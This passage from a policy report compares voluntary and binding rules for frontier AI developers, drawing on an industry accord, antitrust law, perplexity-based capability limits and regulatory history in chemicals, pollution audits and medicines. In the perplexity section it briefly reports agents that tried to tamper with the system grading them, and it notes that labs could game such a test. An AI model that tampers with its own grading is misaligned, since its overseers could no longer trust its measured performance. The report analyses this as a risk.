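The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, welcomes the accord as flexible self-regulation. It likes that a company's controls are checked before anyone is harmed, and that each company can choose a specialist auditor without waiting for the government to license one. In its view, an official rulebook might be out of date by the time companies had learned to follow it. Cato also expects the audit records to help courts distinguish a reckless company from one that had a true accident.

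Cato also thinks the accord is somewhat enforceable, because the promises are public and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, could act against a company that broke them. This is plausible under the agency's present leadership. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson described the agency's work on AI as policing companies that promise more than their products deliver.

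But that kind of enforcement works only for promises specific enough to be proved false, such as a claim to have an external auditor. If a company promised "robust" controls and had weak ones, it could argue for years about whether they were robust, and it would have good reason to make its next promise vaguer.

Cato also worries that the accord would not bind a new developer that never signed it, and that smaller companies had no say in rules that may later become the industry's standard. Another of its concerns is the lack of limits on the government. Officials could punish a company through lawsuits or through export controls like those they had placed on Anthropic's models, and the accord does not say when either would be justified. Fear of such punishment can make a company comply, even with demands that have nothing to do with safety.

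Critics mainly complain that the accord has no penalties. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors bank regulators station inside large banks. Karpf, writing before the accord, replied that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. That objection also applies to the accord's auditors, who can inform a board but cannot compel it to act. Mowshowitz doubts that reports alone would restrain a company that set out to manipulate them.

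Secrecy makes this worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can keep to a safe pace if each would soon learn that the other had sped up. Under the accord, each company's audit reports go to its own directors, so OpenAI gets no new reason to believe that Google is being careful. Publishing the reports would still not reduce the reward for finishing first, which is why Gan found that audits alone would not slow the race. The accord may well improve the labs' internal controls, which would be useful, but it does little about the problem the chief executives said they were worried about.

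### Moats and public protection

Regulatory capture means bending rules or regulators to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Ferguson raised this objection three days after Amodei's essay. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." In business, a moat is anything that protects an established company from newcomers. Ferguson was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic.

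Il Foglio explains that a company might build the moat by adopting an expensive practice and then asking the state to impose it on everyone, so that its rivals bear the cost too. The article cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally when the shops were closed. Il Foglio complains that in AI the same party makes the moral case for the rules and profits from them.

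Mixed motives among a rule's supporters do not show whether the rule is good. Whether the Sunday law reduced drunkenness did not depend on who profited from it. The details of a proposal are better evidence, because a company that wants protection from rivals would write different rules than a public that wants protection from accidents.

Fixed costs are one such detail. A $20 million audit takes 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 20% from one that earns $100 million. A law that requires this audit of both may keep the smaller one out of the market. Exempting small companies would solve that problem but miss a small company with a dangerous model. A threshold based on what a model can do serves the public interest better than one based on the developer's size.

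The form of a limit also matters. A leading company might have a capability of 100 and gain 20 points a year, while a follower has 80 and gains 30 because it can copy what works. One rule could cap each company's gain at 10 points a year. Another could bar a company from passing 110 until it proves that its safeguards are good enough. If neither company has proved this after a year, their positions are as follows.

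| | No rule | At most 10 points a year | Nobody passes 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| **Follower** | 110 | 90 | 110 |
| **Leader's advantage** | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The leader reaches the same level under both rules, so the public faces about the same danger from the most capable model. But the uniform speed limit preserves the leader's 20-point advantage for as long as the limit lasts, while the ceiling removes it. A leader that supported only the speed limit would deserve suspicion. Legislators could fix the speed limit by applying it only to frontier models, which would let followers catch up.

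Ferguson said in August that competition between model developers was "pretty ferocious" and that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling. If he is right, newcomers are a greater threat to established companies, which would therefore benefit more from barriers to entry. In the race models, more competitors also usually make a race more dangerous.

The accord's six signatories develop the standards among themselves, which is another sign of possible capture, since capture can happen without a law. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has an interest too, because a smaller developer gains when the leaders' preferred rules fail, but his objection still counts against the accord.

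The evidence on Anthropic itself is mixed. The American Conservative alleges that the company is too close to its evaluators. The evaluator METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine says part of its funding comes from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The magazine also says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as another evaluator. A law could reduce that conflict of interest by having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluators.

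However, in the passages of his second essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei opposes two provisions that an established company would normally want. He argues that a federal law should mostly leave states free to adopt stricter rules, and that compliance with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. These positions are also easy to take until a bill is before Congress, when Anthropic's lobbying on the two provisions will show whether it meant them.

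### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the *per se* rule, courts condemn some kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, without considering whether they had any benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

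Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, because competitors would be agreeing to produce less or to produce later. If the court found that the agreement did nothing else, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. A court would view an agreement to fund safety research jointly very differently if each company still set its own timetable.

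The labs' case for slowing down together has the same form as a defence the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was bad for safety.

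Officials distinguish between sharing information and restricting development. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered the labs a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate work of this kind needs no exemption. They can cite a 2014 policy statement in which the two antitrust agencies said companies may normally share technical details of cyberattacks. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver just to talk to Anthropic and Google about safety.

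None of this clearly covers an agreement about speed. Guidance from the agencies would help, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state prosecutors, and an agency cannot create an exemption that Congress has not passed. This may be why the companies' request grew. Amodei had written about a narrow exemption in his essay, but in October Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad one that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

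Antitrust law therefore weakens the main alternative to regulation, an agreement among the developers themselves. The two racing developers in the payoff table would sign a contract to test in full, and Han and colleagues' voluntary commitments worked because those who broke them faced a sanction. But courts do not enforce illegal contracts, so a lab that signed a pacing agreement and then sped up might owe the others nothing. The labs that kept to it could face lawsuits from customers. If a legislature sets the limit instead, the companies need no agreement among themselves, and the limit also covers those that would have refused to sign.

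Asking for such a law is also legally safer for the companies than privately agreeing to slow down. Since a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against lorry firms, US courts have generally treated joint lobbying for legislation as lawful, even when the lobbyists want to harm their competitors. Rival labs can therefore campaign together for a legal limit on the pace of AI development. Unfortunately, the same protection covers joint campaigns for rules that would shield them from competition.

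The argument shows only that a common pace probably needs the government's help, which could be permission rather than a command. Congress could pass an exemption for agreements that an official had approved and could monitor. In a stag hunt, where each company wants to be careful if the others are, permission might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, the exemption would also have to allow enforceable penalties. Either way, the companies would choose the pace that suited them, which, as with Gan's common rule, might not suit the public or their customers.

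### If a foreign rival keeps going

Opponents of domestic rules often say that China would overtake the United States and build the dangerous systems anyway. That would make a rule futile only if it added at least as much danger abroad as it removed at home. Suppose US systems carry a 10% risk of disaster and Chinese systems 5%. If a US rule cuts the US risk to 6%, but Chinese developers gain ground and become bolder, raising the Chinese risk to 7%, the total still falls from roughly 15% to 13%.

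For many rules, the foreign increase should be small. A duty to contain agents during tests takes a developer little time, and it protects companies like Hugging Face whatever China does. A duty to guard model weights may even increase the US lead, since a foreign rival that cannot steal a model has to build one. Amodei favours both stronger protection against theft and restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The objection is much more serious for a speed limit, because it directly reduces the US lead.

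In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the belief that a country gains security by giving up safety rules. He argues that this belief rests on three false promises: that speed brings a lasting lead, that fewer rules mean more innovation, and that deregulation makes a country safer. Against the first, he observes that the measured gap between the best US and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Against the third, he argues that unregulated models give hostile states and terrorists better tools.

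The third point seems the strongest, because a country's own lax safeguards can harm it however far ahead it is. The first can support either side of the debate. If leads vanish within months, racing brings little lasting advantage, but a country that slows down also has only months to spare. Benchmarks from early 2025 also do not establish how large the lead is now. Alberto thought in September 2026 that China was too far behind for pacing to threaten the Western lead, while the AI Futures Project estimated that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted US industry.

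The word "race" obscures some of these questions. Unlike a race, AI development may have no finish line, several countries could profit from it, and moving fast could harm even the leader, whose own system might cause the disaster. In *Time* magazine in 2023, the researcher Katja Grace instead compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but each person is tempted to sprint in case somebody else does, and every sprinter makes the ice more likely to break.

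Whether the picture fits depends on how much danger one more sprinter adds. In the earlier example based on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that stayed out of a race expected −8 and one that joined expected −5, so it joined. That assumed a 40% risk of catastrophe whether it joined or not. If joining raises the risk to 60%, the company expects

0.5 × 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −10

and does better to stay out, even though its rival continues. The answer changes when the risk with both in the race passes 52%. A government that believes a faster race is much more dangerous thus has a selfish reason for restraint, with or without a treaty.

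Grace also argued, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), that coordination may be easier than people assume and need not involve a world government. Scientists and states have held back from human cloning and from some kinds of genetic engineering and geoengineering, often because enough of them came to agree that going ahead was a bad idea. These cases disprove the claim that humanity builds everything it can. They are weaker evidence about AI, because human cloning wasn't earning anyone billions of dollars a year and military leaders didn't expect it to win a war.

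The US-China talks of 2026 are more direct evidence, but so far they support her view only a little. The first official reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile. Alberto quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Amodei invites this response to some extent, because he asks for China's cooperation while proposing to tighten the chip restrictions that China most resents.

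Yet later that month the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei praised in his second essay. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary spoke of an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement mentioned it.

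A hotline helps once something has gone wrong, but it doesn't restrain either country's developers, and nothing public suggests that the two governments have discussed a limit on speed. A US legislator should therefore plan for China not slowing down. That rules out the 51 extra months of Gan's ideal common rule, but leaves room for duties that take little time and perhaps for a delay shorter than the US lead.

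### Can anyone measure a capability limit?

On 30 November, the day news of Amodei's second essay spread, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Because a ceiling of this kind lets followers catch up, it is harder to dismiss as a way to shield leading labs from competition than a uniform speed limit would be.

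A ceiling needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each word before seeing it. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub> are the probabilities it gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>

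Suppose a model gives four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, and a limit would bar labs from going below a set figure without permission.

The measure is attractive because it is a single number and easy for a lab to calculate. It also falls fairly smoothly as developers use more data and computing power, so a lab could see a limit approaching. A test of whether a model can design a weapon takes far longer, and people often disagree about what the result means.

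Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success at tasks.

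After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it on tasks, gives it tools, lets it reason for longer and runs many copies together, all of which can make the system more capable without improving its predictions. A limit on perplexity would not distinguish one copy of OpenAI's research model from a swarm of 1,200, because both have the same perplexity.

A lab close to the limit could also game the test easily, by training its model to spread its guesses more widely on the kind of text the test uses. This would worsen the score without changing the model's skill at writing code. A secret test would be harder to game, but somebody independent would have to keep it secret and run it.

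Kaplan's third and most troubling objection is that if labs can no longer improve a model's predictions, they will put the spare computing power into whatever the limit leaves free. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model trained to pursue a score may learn to cheat, as the July agents did when they tried to tamper with the system that graded them. A badly chosen limit could therefore make models more dangerous at the same level of measured capability.

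Kaplan's company also has a stake in the choice of measure, since any measure will suit some labs better than others. Still, his objections are to the measure itself, and a regulator who adopted perplexity would face all of them. Making the limit compulsory would, if anything, increase the reward for gaming it. Several measures together would be harder to evade: predictions on secret texts, the computing power used in all stages of training, success at long tasks, and the share of research that AI performs by itself. But each extra measure brings its own disputes, and the evaluators would need records that the labs have so far been reluctant to open fully.

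## Binding and voluntary rules in chemicals, pollution control and medicines

Environmental and drug regulators have spent decades trying to get reliable records from reluctant companies, and economists have estimated the effects of some of their rules. The best-studied cases include a voluntary programme for US chemical companies, a trial of pollution audits in India, and a 1962 law that made US drug companies prove their products worked.

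Almost none of this research directly compares a binding rule with a voluntary one. Chemical companies that joined the voluntary programme had to obey the same laws as those that stayed out. The Indian trial compared two versions of a compulsory audit, and the 1962 law replaced a looser binding rule with a stricter one. The researchers could only estimate whether a particular promise or rule changed what companies did, and they did not measure whether competition had caused the original problem.

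### Responsible Care: a promise without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed most people did not distinguish one company from another, so careful companies suffered for the failings of careless ones. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created the Responsible Care programme and made participation a condition of membership.

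Members promised to follow ten principles and more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that these specified what companies should do without setting results they had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and antitrust law limited the penalties it could impose.

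King and Lenox could test the programme only because a separate, binding rule had produced the data. Since 1987, US manufacturers above a certain size have had to report each plant's emissions of listed toxic chemicals to the EPA. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, until 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

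The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than similar companies that did not, and they then improved more slowly, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. A second analysis compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. It estimated a larger gap (0.070), but this could have been due to chance because few companies changed status. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had not sped up its members' progress but were cautious about claiming that it had slowed them.

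Non-members may not be a reliable comparison group, though. After 1990 their annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to companies that had not joined. If so, the programme helped non-members improve, and comparing members with them understates its benefit.

### Did joining make plants dirtier?

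A company that expected trouble cutting its pollution might have joined for advice or to deflect criticism, and would have improved slowly even if it had not joined. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses instrumental variables to correct for this. These are facts that affect whether a plant's owner joins but do not otherwise affect that plant's pollution.

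An earlier version of the research, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the idea with Dow Chemical. If officials in New Jersey make Dow clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the promised work. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also belongs to a member, even though nobody in Louisiana has put pressure on it. If such plants become cleaner than similar plants whose owners faced no such pressure elsewhere, membership is the likely reason.

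In contrast, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not help it in Louisiana. If it did help, the Louisiana plant would become cleaner, so an error in this assumption would not explain the increase in pollution. The size of the increase is less certain. The earlier version covered fewer plants and found no average change in pollution per employee, though air pollution rose by 7% to 9% in a few of its analyses. Neither version found that the programme made plants cleaner on average.

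A safety promise could make conduct worse by acting as what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". When outsiders cannot tell a voluntary program's careful members from its careless ones, a careless company gains a good reputation and escapes the pressure that had been making it improve. After an accident, it can also point to its membership as evidence that it followed normal practice. An AI developer could benefit in both ways by signing an accord that keeps audit reports private.

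### Fewer accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted 304 accidents at 2,963 plants over the same period, each of which killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%.

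This estimate is fragile. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and members' plants had more accidents than other plants (1.59 per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12). The estimated benefit depends on the model's prediction that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, almost four times the rate at non-members' plants.

The model also produces an impossible result. It predicts that, without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants, but 6.70 of the kinds most relevant to the codes, which are a subset of that total. A different method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme may well have prevented accidents, but probably far fewer than 69% of them.

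If self-regulation did reduce accidents but not pollution, companies' financial incentives may explain the difference. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that an accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, whereas several of the pollutants were unregulated, so cutting them did not necessarily pay. On this account, self-regulation works better where companies bear more of the harm themselves.

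But the costs differed too. Managers could prevent accidents by giving safety more attention, while cutting pollution required new equipment. With only two outcomes to compare, nobody can tell which difference mattered more.

For AI, both explanations predict that developers will keep promises that cost little or protect the company, but will be less reliable about expensive measures that protect people outside it.

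### Regulators in the background

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear operators inspect one another. In his book, Joseph Rees credits the institute with making accidents much less likely. The institute had fewer members than the chemical association, and government regulation limited competition among its members. It could also call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to which it twice passed its findings. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

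Frontier developers are few enough to watch one another as closely as nuclear operators do, but they compete fiercely, and no regulator backs up the White House accord. Their shared reputation is also an unreliable motive, because a trade association can protect it by changing public opinion instead of its members' conduct.

King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant average effect on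 accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Outside checks may also achieve little when the inspected company is the inspector's customer.

### The Gujarat audit trial

The Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire outside auditors since 1996. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the system produced unreliable information, despite rules that appear strict. The regulator can ban auditors who file false reports, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a plant that submits no audit can lose its electricity and water.

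Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, explain how this happens even with such safeguards:

1. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee.
2. An honest report of heavy pollution could lead to a fine or closure, so the plant prefers an auditor with a reputation for leniency.
3. Auditors who want repeat business therefore report that the plant is within the legal limits.
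4. Once both sides know what the report will contain, taking samples is a waste of money, so lenient auditors skip some of them and cut their prices.
5. Honest auditors cannot match those prices. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, but plants paid an average of about $480.
6. The regulator stops taking the reports seriously, so false ones rarely get anyone into trouble.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years to change these incentives. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants, most of them textile factories, to a new system. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover an honest audit. Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit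 and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Near the end of the trial, technicians repeated readings at plants in both groups. Combining the estimates for all pollutants gives roughly these shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | According to auditors | According to repeat readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing system** | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| **New system** | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

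The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false passes. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the change. This is close to the matched comparison Ingham and Wiens recommend, in which the same people work under different institutions.

The plants also polluted less under the new system. Their average pollution about six months after the last audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For one common measure of organic waste, which averaged about 190 milligrams per litre, a fall of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit.

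Yet the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Honest reports seem to have changed conduct mainly where they were likely to lead to a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

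The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant. They tested the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began.

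The White House accord lets each AI developer choose its external auditor, so the first three steps of the problem could easily recur. Random assignment and payment from a common fund would be fairly simple to copy if there were enough qualified evaluators. But Gujarat's auditors needed only about a day per visit, while an AI evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits.

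The repeat readings would be much harder to adapt to AI testing. Technicians who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but two teams that test whether a model could help someone build a weapon may disagree in good faith. Paying them to agree would encourage them to copy each other.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative: the authority secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could train a dangerous behaviour into a test copy of a model and record which evaluators found it. Artificial flaws may be easier to find than real ones, but an evaluator who missed most of them would clearly not be doing the job.

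Better auditing would also need something like Gujarat's penalties behind it, and the accord has none.

### The 1962 drug amendments

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, mostly in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had the power to assess the safety of new drugs and had not approved thalidomide for sale. Congress responded in 1962 by also requiring companies to prove that a drug was effective before selling it.

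Between 1951 and 1962, companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities a year in the United States, meaning drugs with a single active ingredient that was new to the market. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) attributed a marked fall in innovation to the cost of complying with the law.

Fewer new drugs could still be an improvement if the missing ones were useless. To find out, Peltzman estimated the benefits to buyers beyond the price they paid, and supplemented this with experts' ratings of drugs. Suppose each missing drug that worked would have given patients a net benefit of 2, and each one that did not would have wasted 3. If *s* is the share of missing drugs that did not work, the law is worthwhile when

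3*s* > 2(1 − *s*)

which requires *s* to be above 40%. With his own figures, Peltzman concluded that the lost benefits greatly exceeded the waste avoided, and that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account in a libertarian magazine, put the net cost in sickness and death at $300–400 million a year. It added that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without making ineffective drugs any less common.

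Critics replied that drug research might have slowed anyway, because scientists had already made the easier discoveries. The thalidomide scandal could also have made companies and doctors more cautious without any new law. Counting drugs is a crude measure, since a minor variation on an existing treatment counts as much as the first drug for an untreated disease.

Sales are also a poor guide to whether a drug works. Congress acted because doctors and patients often could not tell whether a drug was effective. When the FDA later reviewed 3,443 products from before 1962, it judged 1,051 (about 30%) to be ineffective. That is below the 40% threshold in the example, but the threshold depends on how much harm a useless drug does, especially to someone who takes it instead of an effective one.

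### The comparison with Britain

Comparison with Britain helps test whether American drug research would have slowed without the 1962 law. British scientists faced the same technical difficulties, and thalidomide had done far more damage there than in the United States. Economists compared how many new drugs each country's companies discovered and introduced for a given amount of research spending. Between the start and end of the 1960s, this number fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If shared causes explain the threefold fall, something else halved American output for the same spending, and the 1962 law is the obvious candidate.

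The comparison may understate the US law's effect. British companies also wanted to sell their drugs in America, so the law may have held back their research as well.

For most of the decade, Britain also relied on a voluntary system. From 1964 a committee of experts reviewed the safety of new drugs but had no legal power to ban them. The manufacturers' associations promised that their members would not sell a drug against the committee's advice. Parliament's compulsory licences replaced this system in 1971. Of the evidence from these industries, the contrast between Britain and the United States comes closest to a comparison of a voluntary rule with a binding one. But the committee judged mainly safety, while the FDA also judged effectiveness, so the difference in results may come from what each country checked rather than whether the check was compulsory.

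The voluntary system also let through some drugs that patients would have been better off without. Practolol, a heart drug, went on sale in Britain in 1970 and seriously damaged some patients' eyes before its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s. The FDA never approved practolol, so a study that counted every drug unavailable to Americans as a loss would wrongly include it.

### Why prevented harm is hard to count

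The disasters a regulator prevents are harder to observe than the effects of delaying a drug, because there are no victims to count and rarely another country where the same disaster happened anyway. A delayed drug can be identified by name and launch date, and patients abroad are often already benefiting from it.

Rare disasters make the problem worse. Imagine a law that completely prevents a type of disaster with a 5% chance of happening in any year. Over the eight years from 1963 to 1970, the chance that no such disaster would have happened even without the law is

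0.95<sup>8</sup> = 66%

A study of those years would therefore have a two-in-three chance of finding no benefit, even if the law worked perfectly. But if each disaster cost $8 billion, the law would save an average of $400 million a year, which equals the upper figure in Reason.

The same calculation could make a useless law look effective, so near misses such as practolol are better evidence. For AI, regulators could record each serious flaw that reviewers find in a model before release, and later check whether similar flaws caused harm in unreviewed models.

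Peltzman's conclusion does not apply directly to a licence for AI models. The 1962 law required proof that a drug worked, but customers can often find out that a chatbot is useless by using it. Proposals to license AI are mostly about danger to other people, so they are more like the earlier power to judge a drug's safety, which Peltzman was not evaluating. Bad drugs also mainly harm the patients who take them rather than other people, so patients and their doctors have some reason to avoid them.

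Delay from review is a drawback for AI too, and may be a greater one than for medicines. A drug can take a decade to develop and remain useful for several more, so a year's review takes up a small part of its life, but a frontier model may be out of date within a year. Another difference is that a clinical trial tests one substance for a particular use, whereas people use general-purpose models for tasks their developers never considered.

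Regulators can speed up approval without abandoning it. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This supports a fast route for products whose delay would be especially harmful. However, vaccine reviewers could rely on established trial methods that AI evaluators do not yet have.

### How far the analogies go

The conditions behind these results differ from those in AI in several ways:

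| | Chemicals | Pollution audits | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number under study** | About 1,500 companies | 473 plants | Dozens of companies | A handful of companies |
| **Visibility of harm** | Accidents are obvious, illness from pollution is not | Low without sampling | Often hard to separate from the patient's illness | Some cyberattacks are obvious, other harms are hard to trace to a model |
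| **Speed of change** | Years | Years | About a decade per drug | Months |
| **Can outsiders measure compliance?** | Emissions yes, management practices with difficulty | Yes, by repeating the readings | Yes, with expensive trials | Simple duties yes, dangerous capabilities only partly |

The last row matters most for choosing a rule. King and Lenox used the US emissions register to show that a well-regarded programme was not speeding up its members' progress, and they warned that such research would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no measure comparable to kilograms of toxic waste. Customers cannot judge safety for themselves either, and Askell and colleagues compare them to buyers of aviation software. A regulator can fairly easily check whether a developer reported an incident or gave an evaluator access, but not whether its safeguards are "adequate".

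The speed of AI development limits how much can be learned from experience. The chemical studies needed about ten years of data, and the Gujarat trial took two years. By the time a similar study of an AI rule was finished, developers might be building quite different systems. A legislature that wants evidence in time would have to start collecting data before the rule takes effect, so that researchers have a baseline.

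The small number of developers makes supervision easier but experiments harder. There are only 20 ways to choose three developers out of six. If a regulator randomly chose three for a new type of audit and all three then did better than the other three, there would still be a one in 20 chance of seeing that result even if the audit had no effect. Any less clear-cut result would be weak evidence. A regulator could instead randomise within companies, for instance by assigning evaluators at random to hundreds of separate tests. That could show which way of choosing and paying evaluators produces the most accurate reports, but not whether a developer under binding rules takes more care overall.

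## The first binding laws for frontier developers

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. The bill never became law, but a much narrower successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

### What the first bill required

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1047's successor, also summarises SB 1047. The earlier bill covered models trained with about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down and reasonable measures against critical harm. It would then have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable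 risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have helped to set auditing standards and update the list of covered models.

If a model caused deaths or damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat offence.

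Under SB 1047, a developer would have judged a model's risk itself and could have released the model without an official's approval, so the bill did not create a licensing system. A court might have decided later that the developer had judged the risk badly.

### The veto

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom rejected it on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gives three main reasons:

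- **Size:** the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. The public might therefore feel safer than it was.
- **Use:** the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model for risky purposes, and applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.
- **Evidence:** Newsom wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

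Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that it might have to act without Congress. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener also rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

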